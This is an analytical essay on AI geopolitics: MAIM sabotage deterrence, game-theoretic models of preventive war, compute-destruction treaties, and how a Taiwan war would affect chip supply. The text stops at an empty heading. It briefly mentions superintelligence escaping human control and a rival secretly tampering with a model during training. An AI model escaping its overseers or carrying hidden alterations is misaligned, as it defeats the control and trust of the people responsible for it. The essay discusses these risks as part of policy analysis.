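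The threat of a delay may not deter anyone. According to Rehman and colleagues, a country loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it might as well take the chance. As an invented example, suppose winning the race is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. If sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of ending the project, racing is worth 1 on average, minus nine-tenths of any harm the sabotage does beyond ending the project. The country stops only if that extra harm exceeds about 1.1. If sabotage works only half the time, the extra harm has to exceed 10, the value of winning.

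*Deterrence by denial* convinces a rival that its project will fail, while *deterrence by punishment* convinces it that even success would leave it worse off. MAIM relies mainly on denial. MIRI argues that if denial is unreliable, a government has to add punishment, such as attacks on targets outside the AI industry, which increases the danger of a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it never stops a country determined to race. Tying threats to the riskiest methods, especially automated AI research, gives laboratories a reason to choose slower ones. Defending against sabotage also uses money that would otherwise go into research. A country that ignores every warning reveals its intentions, which would help a rival justify stronger measures. Their argument is stronger if a country gets something in return for stopping. In the invented numbers, if a verified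 halt by both countries were worth 3 to each, the country facing reliable sabotage would prefer the halt to racing even if the attack did no extra harm. Delaney thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for American ones, since a government frightened enough to attack would also be willing to slow down.

The leader might instead put its data centres underground, or spread training across many sites. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, raise this both as a prediction and as an option for Washington, which could harden its projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more sympathetic to MAIM, which they see as a way to reach a mutual slowdown.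 But they warn that if projects can withstand cyberattacks, deterrence depends on missile threats alone and becomes unstable.

Hardening would therefore remove the intermediate options for sabotage first. A rival that could no longer interfere quietly would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a data centre. Delaney notes that compute is still highly centralised, and that defending it would take long enough for China to catch up. His point holds as long as the largest training runs need very large sites, but would weaken if laboratories learned to train equally good models across many small ones.

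### Pressure to strike early

The RAND critics worry most about crises. They wrote in 2025 that each government would watch the other with near paranoia, never sure when the critical moment had come, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) sets out a formal model in which deterrence lasts only while the follower still has time to respond, so the country that is behind may be tempted to attack preventively. The leader has a reason to hurry, because reaching superintelligence before the attack would probably let it prevent the attack.

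Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this danger exists but blame the race for it. In their view, rational states that don't cooperate will escalate in any case, and countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of stealing or disrupting their rivals' models. Known escalation ladders and regular talks would at least make the escalation slower and easier to interpret. This is persuasive if governments already believe that superintelligence means domination. If they don't, convincing them of it could create the fear that the ladder is supposed to manage. Delaney includes raising China's concern about the race among the policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM.

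The threats may also be too dangerous to carry out. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Beijing would have to weigh the risk of nuclear war even if it used only cyberattacks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also say policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. But they think a government might accept the risk of war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see its rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion.

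### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang chose the name MAIM, which echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), and much of the criticism attacks the resemblance. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, a visible attack, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. The other three are doubtful, because nobody knows whether a country's means of retaliation would survive an AI-enabled attack, whether sabotage would succeed, or whether people would keep control of the AI, which, unlike a nuclear weapon, might act on its own.

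Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In his view, MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being able to strike first successfully, which makes a permanent threat of pre-emption the basis of stability.

Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this difference from MAD but deny that it matters. They say MAIM is pre-emption and doesn't depend on retaliation, or on attribution, because a laboratory that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back, whoever the saboteur is. They compare it with the American effort to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison fits the mechanism much better than MAD does, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to answer an attack with, whereas the United States and China both have them. The risk of retaliation also undercuts part of the claim about attribution. A laboratory might not care who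 damaged its data centre, but its government would, and might retaliate against the wrong country.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney, who co-wrote the IAPS critique, later restated the argument as three premises and gave each a probability. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China carries out the sabotage.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
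2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 per cent. Delaney reads this as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, and possibly by much longer. But his second premise already includes a six-month delay, so his definitions suggest that the chance of such a delay is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the delay occurs and Washington then gives way. Neither figure fully covers deterrence that succeeds without an attack, though Delaney mentions that Washington might decide not to race, at least visibly, if it expected to lose such a confrontation.

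Delaney says that he treats the premises as largely independent. If his 60 per cent figures are conditional, as his wording implies, he doesn't need that assumption, because conditional probabilities can be multiplied without it. It matters only if he judged each premise separately, since the premises could then affect one another. He names one such link himself, which is that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response. China would then mostly attack when Washington was likely to give way, which raises the third figure. The opposite link is just as easy to imagine, since the prospect of American dominance that frightens China might make Washington more determined to keep it.

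| Assumption | Calculation | Chance that all three premises hold |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney's figures | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China attacks mainly when Washington is likely to give way | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 34% |
| The stakes that frighten China also harden Washington | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| Every figure 0.1 lower | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 15% |
| Every figure 0.1 higher | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 39% |

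A common cause could also make all three premises more or less likely together. Suppose there is an even chance of a serious AI accident that alarms both governments. With the accident the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and without it they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The averages are still 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, but the chance that all three premises hold rises to about 33 per cent (the average of 58 and 8). The correlations matter about as much as a modest change in Delaney's guesses. The guesses themselves are a larger source of uncertainty, since no government has faced the situation they describe. Patell and Guest of GovAI and IAPS, who study how the United States could reassure its rivals, note that writers on the subject differ dramatically about how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

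### Whether governments should want it

Whether MAIM will happen and whether it is desirable are separate questions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued both that it describes the world and that governments should strengthen it, and Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred the two claims. One reply under Wildeford and Delaney's essay defended the paper but conceded that it could have been clearer. Delaney's 25 per cent estimate concerns only what will happen.

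For the other question he compares three outcomes: a confrontation that ends in nuclear war, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China doesn't interrupt. Whether MAIM is better than racing depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers make superintelligence safe, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one that America dominates. Suppose that the shared and the American futures are equally good, and that nuclear war is as bad as losing control of AI. If a slowdown raises the chance of safe superintelligence from 50 to 70 per cent, MAIM is the better choice as long as its risk of nuclear war stays below about 29 per cent. If the slowdown raises the chance only from 80 to 90 per cent, the limit falls to about 11 per cent. People who think alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) is nearly solved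 will therefore tolerate much less risk of war than people who think it is nearly hopeless, even if they agree about what China might do.

The comparison also leaves out other policies. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, with no single moment that gives one country dominance. He proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI, stay roughly level, gather better intelligence and prepare society for accidents and misuse. He also proposes that they conceal, disperse and defend AI infrastructure, which is nearly the reverse of what MAIM requires. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

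Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, challenge the assumption that no state could trust a rival with superintelligence. They look for ways the United States could commit to not threatening another country's survival. They concede that such a promise would be hard to believe if American dominance were certain, because the gains from breaking it might outweigh any penalty and a later government might have different aims. But China would probably be unsure whether dominance was possible and whether the United States would achieve or abuse it, so less reassurance might be enough to keep China from risking war. Reassurance and resilience look safer than organised threats if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual. Promises will be harder to believe if one laboratory is visibly pulling ahead, and in that case Hendrycks et al. have the stronger argument.

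### Pace, secrecy and security under threats of sabotage

If the threats work, both countries advance slowly and roughly together, and safety researchers gain time. MIRI's exercises suggest that both might instead keep racing while each holds the other back. Even a six-month delay would matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion, so a laboratory near the threshold has a reason to cut its tests short and cross the threshold before an attack comes.

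Under MAIM, a laboratory has a reason to show its data centres to inspectors, because a visible project is less alarming. But a laboratory that expects sabotage will also want to reveal as little as possible about where its chips are and what they are doing. Without agreed inspections, laboratories will probably choose secrecy, and the most advanced projects will become the hardest to monitor.

Security poses the same problem in a more practical way. Delaney says that supporters of MAIM should not want laboratories to reach security level 5, the highest level on RAND's scale for protecting model weights, because rivals need to be able to observe and interfere. One defender of MAIM counts the theft of weights as a form of sabotage that can reduce the pressure for worse kinds by narrowing the gap between the two countries. But weak security could let several states copy a dangerous model at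 once. Delaney adds that China could secretly alter an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so. The laboratory would then have to search the model for hidden changes before the government could rely on it, and a company in a hurry might skip the search.

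## Game models of preventive attack and proposals for deliberate vulnerability

War is costly, so two rational governments should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to. One of his answers, which fits AI closely, is that a country whose power is growing can't make a binding promise not to use that power later.

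### Why a declining country might attack now

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives an example. If Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville, Weakville could hand over 80 per cent of what they dispute, and both would avoid the damage of a war. But if Strongland will be stronger next year, it can then demand the rest, and Weakville may prefer to fight today. In Fearon's account, the weakening country attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, not because it expects an invasion. This can happen even if neither country is greedy or mistaken about the other.

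Fearon's model has a rising state, A, and a declining state, B, which contest a prize worth 1 in every period. Each period A demands a share, and B either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. B attacks in the first period if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is A's chance of winning a war fought now, and p₂ is its chance from the next period on, after the shift in power. The cost of war to B is c, on the same scale as the prize. The discount factor δ (delta) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the states care about the future. When δ is 0.9, a gain in the next period is worth nine-tenths of the same gain today, and holding the whole prize forever is worth 10.

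Suppose, using invented numbers, that δ is 0.9, c is 1 and p₁ is 0.5, meaning even odds today. If a modest American lead in AI raises the United States' chance of winning a war to 55 per cent, the left side is 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.5 = −0.005. This is less than 0.01 on the right, so China doesn't attack. If automated AI research instead raises that chance to 80 per cent, the left side becomes 0.22 and China attacks, because it expects a payoff of 4 from fighting now and at most 1.9 from waiting. With these numbers, China attacks if the American chance of winning suddenly rises above about 57 per cent, seven points higher than today.

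The speed of the rise matters as much as its size. If the increase from 50 to 80 per cent came in ten steps of three points, the left side would stay negative at every step and China would never attack. Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many uneven steps therefore also implies a lower risk of war.

The historical support is mixed. Fearon cites A. J. P. Taylor's view that every great-power war between 1848 and 1918 began as a preventive war. But in Fearon's main example, Germany in 1914, he concludes only that fear of growing Russian power made German leaders more willing to run risks. They seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

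### Nuclear weapons and the size of the shift

The inequality applies only if A's later demand falls short of the whole prize, which in the second example requires B's loss from war, c, to be 2 or less. If c is larger, A can later take everything, so B must choose between war and a single good period followed by nothing. With even odds, war is worth 5 − c to B and the good period is worth 1, so B attacks only if c is less than 4. A loss of 4 or more, which is 40 per cent of everything at stake, deters B however large the shift.

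A nuclear war would presumably cost more than that. The worst peace in the model, losing the prize, is worth zero, but a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to destroy its country would value peace below zero and might accept a much more costly war.

Thirty years after his article, Fearon argued in the Perry World House volume that AGI probably won't produce such a shift between nuclear powers. He assumes that AGI obeys the laws of physics and that the weaker country has arranged its nuclear forces to survive a first strike. To overturn nuclear deterrence, the leading country would need either a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. The weaker country could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, choose its moves at random or hide bombs in the rival's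 territory. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which strength decides, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. An AGI-driven economic boom would therefore give the leading country little power to conquer or coerce a nuclear rival. Fearon still expects AGI to help in fights over marginal territory, and he admits that the countermeasures could themselves be dangerous. He thinks a decisive first mover is too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attacks.

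Rendall and colleagues are less reassured. They study the same two rivals but assume that superintelligence could follow AGI quickly and escape human control, so the AI itself might win. They object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because it is hard to define, when a threat that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable. They also describe how misjudgement could start a war if a government entered a crisis without knowing that a rival had already penetrated its computers, since both sides could then expect to win. They don't think China is clearly racing to superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

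Beliefs also matter most in RAND's research on preventive attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out the variables that raise or lower the pressure on states to go to war, either to secure the benefits of AGI or to deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI sums up the paper's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Burdette's work is at the sceptical end of the literature on preventive conflict, but this finding creates a dilemma for government advisers, because explaining how powerful AI might become could make an attack more tempting. In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI, though he concedes that companies seeking investment have strong incentives to do so.

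### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Fearon's model begins with a shift in power that is already under way. Other models are about why two countries would choose policies that lead to such a shift. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a RAND paper, models the United States and China as players in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In the model, cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

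Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both countries get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they sabotage each other, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each country gets one point more by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and end up with 1.

Root then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. The effect of repeated play is surprising, since players who expect to meet again often have a reason to cooperate. Fearon's article suggests one explanation, which is that a player eliminated by the first betrayal cannot retaliate. A country facing a rival's decisive strategic advantage may fear being eliminated in this way.

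The result changes when Root includes dangers that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI weapons. These dangers could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. In the invented game, suppose each saboteur adds an expected loss of 2 to both countries. Against a cooperative rival, sabotage now yields 2 and cooperation yields 3. Against a rival that sabotages, sabotage yields −3 and cooperation yields −2. Cooperation is better in both cases. Whether real governments face this second game depends on how large they believe the shared loss is and whether they think their own restraint would reduce it.

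Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), apply the same game to the decision to accelerate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the choice of game. It starts from a nuclear standoff in which each side gets 0 if neither strikes. A side that strikes a peaceful rival gets −2, because the rival retaliates. If the rival strikes, a side gets −4 by striking too and −5 by holding back. Each side therefore wants to do whatever the other does, and the essay argues that the AI race has much the same structure under plausible assumptions. If so, two governments that expected restraint from each other could both hold back without any change in their interests.

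Fearon doubted that two states would have much trouble with a game like that, since they could talk to each other. Talking is less useful if neither can see whether the other has kept its word. Sarah Kreps's chapter in the Perry World House volume addresses this problem. Her players are governments in a "pre-AGI zone", unsure of each other's abilities, intentions and limits. She assumes that they can observe some signs of progress, such as test results and the scale of training, and that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. On these assumptions, the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, and faster, more visible development would be safer. AGI might later help governments foresee how a rival would interpret a sanction or a blockade.

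Kreps's argument is persuasive for wars that start from misunderstanding, but Fearon's preventive war happens when both sides know exactly how strong the other is. Better information would then show the declining country how little time it has left. Her argument is also weaker if AGI is close. In the same volume, Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people, and he sees that speed as the source of the danger.

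### Making oneself vulnerable on purpose

In Fearon's model, a rising state can also gain by limiting its own strength, because it may then avoid an attack. European powers once did something similar when they let rivals take compensating territory. In the invented example, if the United States also loses 1 by fighting, it expects a total of 4 when its chances jump to 80 per cent and China attacks. If it could hold the rise to 55 per cent, there would be no war and it would get 6.

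The limit is hard to make believable. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests using lie detectors good enough to test whether leaders mean to keep a treaty, or building a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country subdue others. Neither can yet give a rival enough assurance. A cruder method is to leave one's AI projects open to attack, so that the rival can punish a broken promise.

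Mueller is doubtful about deliberate vulnerability. He treats it as a form of reassurance, which is one of three ways to prevent attacks, along with protecting the projects and threatening retaliation. Vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to matter. Nuclear weapons may be a special case, since a few warheads can do so much harm. The American AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies, so making it vulnerable enough would be physically and politically hard. A government also can't get the most out of both protection and vulnerability.

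The threat of retaliation may not deter an attack. A country that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its smaller AI industry to cripple the leader's, and a saboteur that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. But Mueller also questions whether China would want to attack. It might let the Americans make the breakthrough, steal what it could and try to use the technology better.

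In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which vulnerability supports a treaty. The group recommends this path and thinks it plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments make a verified deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI developers continue to acquire chips, while the deal holds back improvements in algorithms and keeps research ideas public.

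The deal depends on *mutually assured compute destruction*. Each country can destroy the other's AI chips, so one that breaks the agreement can expect to lose the hardware it needs to profit from cheating. This resembles MAIM, but the threat backs limits that both sides have accepted and can check, so it avoids the circularity that MIRI found in MAIM. In Fearon's terms, a country that could lose its chips at any moment is less likely to turn a lead into lasting power, so p₂ rises less.

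Destroying chips would kill far fewer people than bombing cities, which makes the threat easier to believe but a surprise attack more tempting. Fearon shows that no peaceful division is stable if the advantage of striking first exceeds the combined harm that war does to the two sides. Suppose a country has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first and 30 per cent if it strikes second, a gap of 0.4. If war does each side harm equal to a quarter of what is at stake, the total is 0.5 and peace can hold. If attacks on chips cut the harm to 0.15 each, the total is 0.3 and it can't. For peace to hold, each country would therefore have to be able to destroy the other's chips even after losing its own, the equivalent of a second-strike capability.

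Chips accumulated under the deal are also "dry tinder" for a renewed race. If a country's stock grows from one million chips to ten million and the other side then destroys 90 per cent of it, a million remain, as many as when the deal began. If the other side hesitates, the race restarts with ten times the compute. One commenter on the announcement adds that a breakthrough in algorithms would have a much bigger effect under this deal than if chips had been restricted instead. Another would prefer governments to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years on its own.

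The disagreement is partly about where better algorithms come from. One commenter estimates that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on compute, so a small laboratory is unlikely to surprise the world. If that is right, though, a growing stock of chips would also make the limits on algorithms harder to maintain. Plan A's defenders can reply that the treaty needn't last for ever. In one reader's summary of the plan, the deal is expected to fail eventually, and the aim is for safety research to get far enough ahead first.

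Hidden chips are a more basic problem, as hidden projects are for MAIM. A commenter points out that the two governments could probably run secret projects with more compute and knowledge than anyone else. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and destroying large data centres would then no longer be enough. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the Perry World House volume, think inspections would expose so many commercial and military secrets that governments would refuse them. Counting chips might expose fewer secrets than examining models, but it wouldn't show what the chips were doing.

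Host countries are a further weak point if some of the compute is abroad, because the threat would then depend partly on governments that had never accepted the bargain. A host might refuse to let either power destroy equipment on its territory, or might seize the chips. It could also be attacked for a breach it had no part in.

### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller take nearly the opposite approach in their AGI Rideout strategy. They also fear that an all-out race could end in disaster, and they blame the danger on the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to be able to cope however AI develops, rather than try to win the race or slow it. To do this, the country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop counters to a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy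 draws on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

In Fearon's condition, hardening raises p₁, the leader's chance of surviving an attack today, while mutual vulnerability limits p₂. The table continues the invented example, with the United States as the rising state and all other values unchanged.

| Situation | p₁ | p₂ | Does China attack? | US total | Chinese total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
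| Sudden rise, no safeguards | 0.50 | 0.80 | Yes | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Deal limits the rise | 0.50 | 0.55 | No | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| United States hardens its projects | 0.75 | 0.80 | No | 8.5 | 1.5 |

Both policies prevent the war, but hardening its projects leaves the United States better off and China much worse off. A leader that can protect itself in time therefore has little reason to accept vulnerability. But hardening is itself a shift in power, and China, seeing its chance of a successful attack shrink, may decide to attack before the work is finished. Frelinger and Mueller's plan for countering hostile weapons could reduce this danger if both countries followed it, because China would then have less to fear from an American breakthrough.

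A country can start building resilience without its rival's consent, and Mueller notes that most protective measures pose little threat to anyone else. The difficulty for Washington would be persuading private companies to pay for spare capacity and tighter security. But resilience wouldn't slow AI development, so it wouldn't give safety researchers the extra ten years that Plan A is meant to provide.

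## What a Taiwan war would do to chip supply and AI development

Most of the chips in American data centres are made in Taiwan, within range of thousands of Chinese missiles, so hardening every data centre in the United States would not protect the factories that supply them. The harm to AI development would depend on the form the conflict took. A customs dispute might delay a few shipments, while an invasion could stop most of the world's production of AI chips for years.

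### From quarantine to open war

A *quarantine* would be a partial closure that China presented as law enforcement. Its coast guard would stop and inspect ships bound for Taiwan, perhaps on behalf of a new customs authority. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said at *Report Launch* (2025), an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that a blockade is an act of war and a quarantine isn't. Beijing therefore has a reason to call almost anything it does a quarantine. Swift said China could accuse Taiwan of breaking Chinese law on chip making and chip exports. Inspectors could then hold back chips meant for American AI companies and let others through.

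A *blockade* would aim to stop nearly all traffic and force Taiwan to accept unification without the losses of a landing. Bloomberg Economics (2026) thinks China might begin with inspections and tighten them. It considers a total blockade unlikely because one might fail and could still lead to war.

An *invasion* would most likely begin if Chinese leaders believed that Taiwan was about to declare independence or otherwise put unification out of reach. China could disguise the preparations as one of its frequent military exercises. Its first missiles might also hit nearby American bases to keep the United States out, but those strikes could draw it in. A *direct war* between the two powers could start that way, or while American warships were escorting cargo through a blockade. Bloomberg Economics doesn't think war is imminent. It considers the most likely path to be rising tension, with collisions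 at sea and more gray-zone pressure.

None of these causes involves AI. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticises AI forecasters for assuming that a war over Taiwan would be about AI, when it could easily break out before either government took AGI seriously. The motive affects the damage, because governments fighting over sovereignty would have less reason to bomb each other's chip factories than governments fighting over compute.

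### What the war games found

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham 2023) describes the best-known public war game of an invasion of Taiwan, run 24 times for CSIS. Teams of experts played China, Taiwan, Japan and the United States in a war set in 2026. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most games covered three or four weeks. According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, the designers based the rules partly on comparable past operations and partly on the probability that a weapon destroys its target. The invasion failed in most runs, but the defenders lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships.

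Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation ran a war game that month with about 30 participants and got a similar result (Taipei Times, 2023). China lost 156 warships and gave up after two weeks. The two games agree partly because American and Japanese forces fought in both. Bloomberg Economics expects China to overwhelm Taiwan's defences quickly if the United States doesn't help.

The same CSIS team then ran 26 games about a blockade for *Lights Out?* (2025). China had four possible levels of force, from coast guard boardings to attacks on Taiwan, the United States and perhaps Japan. Taiwan and the United States had four levels of their own. In 21 games the designers fixed both levels in advance, and in the other five the players could escalate freely. For each week, up to 20 weeks, the models calculated how many ships reached Taiwan and how much electricity it could produce.

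In war games of a Chinese blockade, Taiwan ran out of natural gas in about 10 days, coal in 7 weeks and oil in 20 weeks. When China used submarines and mines and the United States stayed out of the fighting, China destroyed 40 per cent of the ships heading for Taiwan. American convoys kept Taiwan supplied in most of the other games. In one, electricity fell to 35 per cent of its normal level and recovered by the end, but more than a hundred merchant ships were lost. Two of the five free-play games ended with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan.

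The electricity figures are the closest these games come to a forecast of chip output. If no cargo arrived, electricity would fall to about 20 per cent of its normal level in the ninth week, when the coal ran out. At that level all manufacturing stops, including chips, according to Defense News (2025). Rationing would start much earlier, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that gas provides 30 to 40 per cent of Taiwan's electricity. Planes could carry finished chips out of Taiwan, but they couldn't bring in enough fuel to keep the factories running.

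Other exercises have also moved away from simulating landings. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) ran Energy Siege, an exercise on coercion through Taiwan's energy imports. Domino Theory described a Taiwanese exercise, set in 2030, on how markets, foreign workers and industry would react to gray-zone pressure.

These games can't be used to estimate how likely a war is. The CSIS researchers chose their 26 games to cover a range of situations, so two wider wars in five free games don't imply a 40 per cent chance of a wider war. The researchers also left out nuclear weapons, assumed that Taiwan would resist, and used no classified data. The players risked nothing, whereas a Chinese leader who lost such a war might lose power. Foreign Policy's *A Failed Chinese Invasion of Taiwan Would Be Disastrous for Xi Jinping* (2026) criticises war games for concentrating on the first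 days or weeks and neglecting what would follow a failed attack. The years after an attack matter most for AI, because the world would then be trying to rebuild its chip factories.

### How much of the supply is in Taiwan

Published figures for Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, range from 62 to 92 per cent. The lower figure, from Bloomberg Economics, is based on production capacity in 2024. The higher one appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, which takes it from a 2021 source. For the processors inside AI chips, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts TSMC's share at around 90 per cent. That figure is the most relevant to AI, but it measures TSMC's share rather than Taiwan's, and TSMC now makes some chips in Arizona.

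A processor also needs *advanced packaging*, the step that joins it and fast memory into one unit. TSMC does roughly 90 per cent of this too. Packaging is the industry's tightest bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*, and TSMC is adding three more packaging plants in southern Taiwan.

TSMC is spending $265 billion in Arizona, where it started building its fifth factory on 4 December 2026. Only the first is in production. *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that it has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, and that the second should start making more advanced 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027. The third should follow by the end of the decade. Packaging is further behind. TSMC began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, and *TSMC Unveils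 New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026) reports that it plans to open one by 2029. If war broke out in 2027, the Arizona factories could go on making processors, but there would be few places outside Taiwan to package them. The processors would also need memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and a war would disrupt shipping for the first two, which are South Korean.

Estimates of how long it would take to replace Taiwan's output vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* links to one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and to another that world microprocessor production would be stuck at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The 20-month estimate seems optimistic, since TSMC chose its Arizona site in 2020 and took four years to reach volume production there, in peacetime and with its own engineers.

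### The economic cost

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, through missing chips, lost trade and falling markets. South Korea would lose 23 per cent of its GDP and Japan 14.7 per cent. Bloomberg assumed a 40 per cent loss for Taiwan, based on other modern wars.

| First-year loss of GDP | United States | China | World |
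|---|---|---|---|
| US–China war | 6.6% | 11% | 9.6% |
| Year-long blockade | 3.2% | 8.9% | 5.3% |
| Rising tension | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The war figures assume a year of fighting in which neither power attacks the other's homeland. Bloomberg Economics thinks a war of a few months is more plausible, which would make the estimate too high. However, two of the CSIS games included strikes on mainland China. The model also leaves out China's probable ban on exports of critical minerals, and it may underestimate how far stocks would fall, because so much American investment depends on optimism about AI. A crash would make it hard for AI companies to raise money just as chips became scarce.

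### What would happen to the stock of compute

Chips already in American data centres would keep working during a war unless someone attacked them, but new ones would stop arriving, and AI chips typically last only a few years. There is little spare supply to make up for the loss. According to Stratechery, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said that chips, not power, limit the building of data centres.

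Suppose the world's stock of AI compute doubles every year and stands at 100 when the war begins. Without a war, it would reach 200 after one year and 400 after two. If chip shipments stop and no existing chips wear out, it stays at 100, which is half the peacetime level after one year and a quarter after two.

Wear makes less difference at first than one might expect, because about half of a stock that doubles every year is less than a year old. If every chip lasts exactly five years, only 3 per cent of the stock retires in the first year of the war and another 6 per cent in the second. If every chip lasts three years, the losses are 14 and 29 per cent. The last row of the table assumes that factories outside Taiwan keep shipping a quarter as much compute each year as the whole world shipped in the year before the war.

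| Stock of AI compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | Share of peacetime level after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 200 | 400 | 100% |
| Shipments stop, chips last 5 years | 97 | 90 | 23% |
| Shipments stop, chips last 3 years | 86 | 57 | 14% |
| A quarter of shipments continue, chips last 5 years | 110 | 116 | 29% |

Actual growth has been faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and its *AI chips* shows that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, a frozen stock would be at 40 per cent of the peacetime level after one year and 16 per cent after two.

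AI progress would slow by less than these numbers suggest, because researchers would still find better algorithms and companies could drop less valuable uses of their chips. But finding new algorithms takes experiments that need compute, so algorithmic gains would probably shrink too. If shipments resumed after two years at the old rate, the stock of compute would stay about two years behind its peacetime path. The gap would be longer if the factories had been destroyed.

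### Whether the United States or China would lose more

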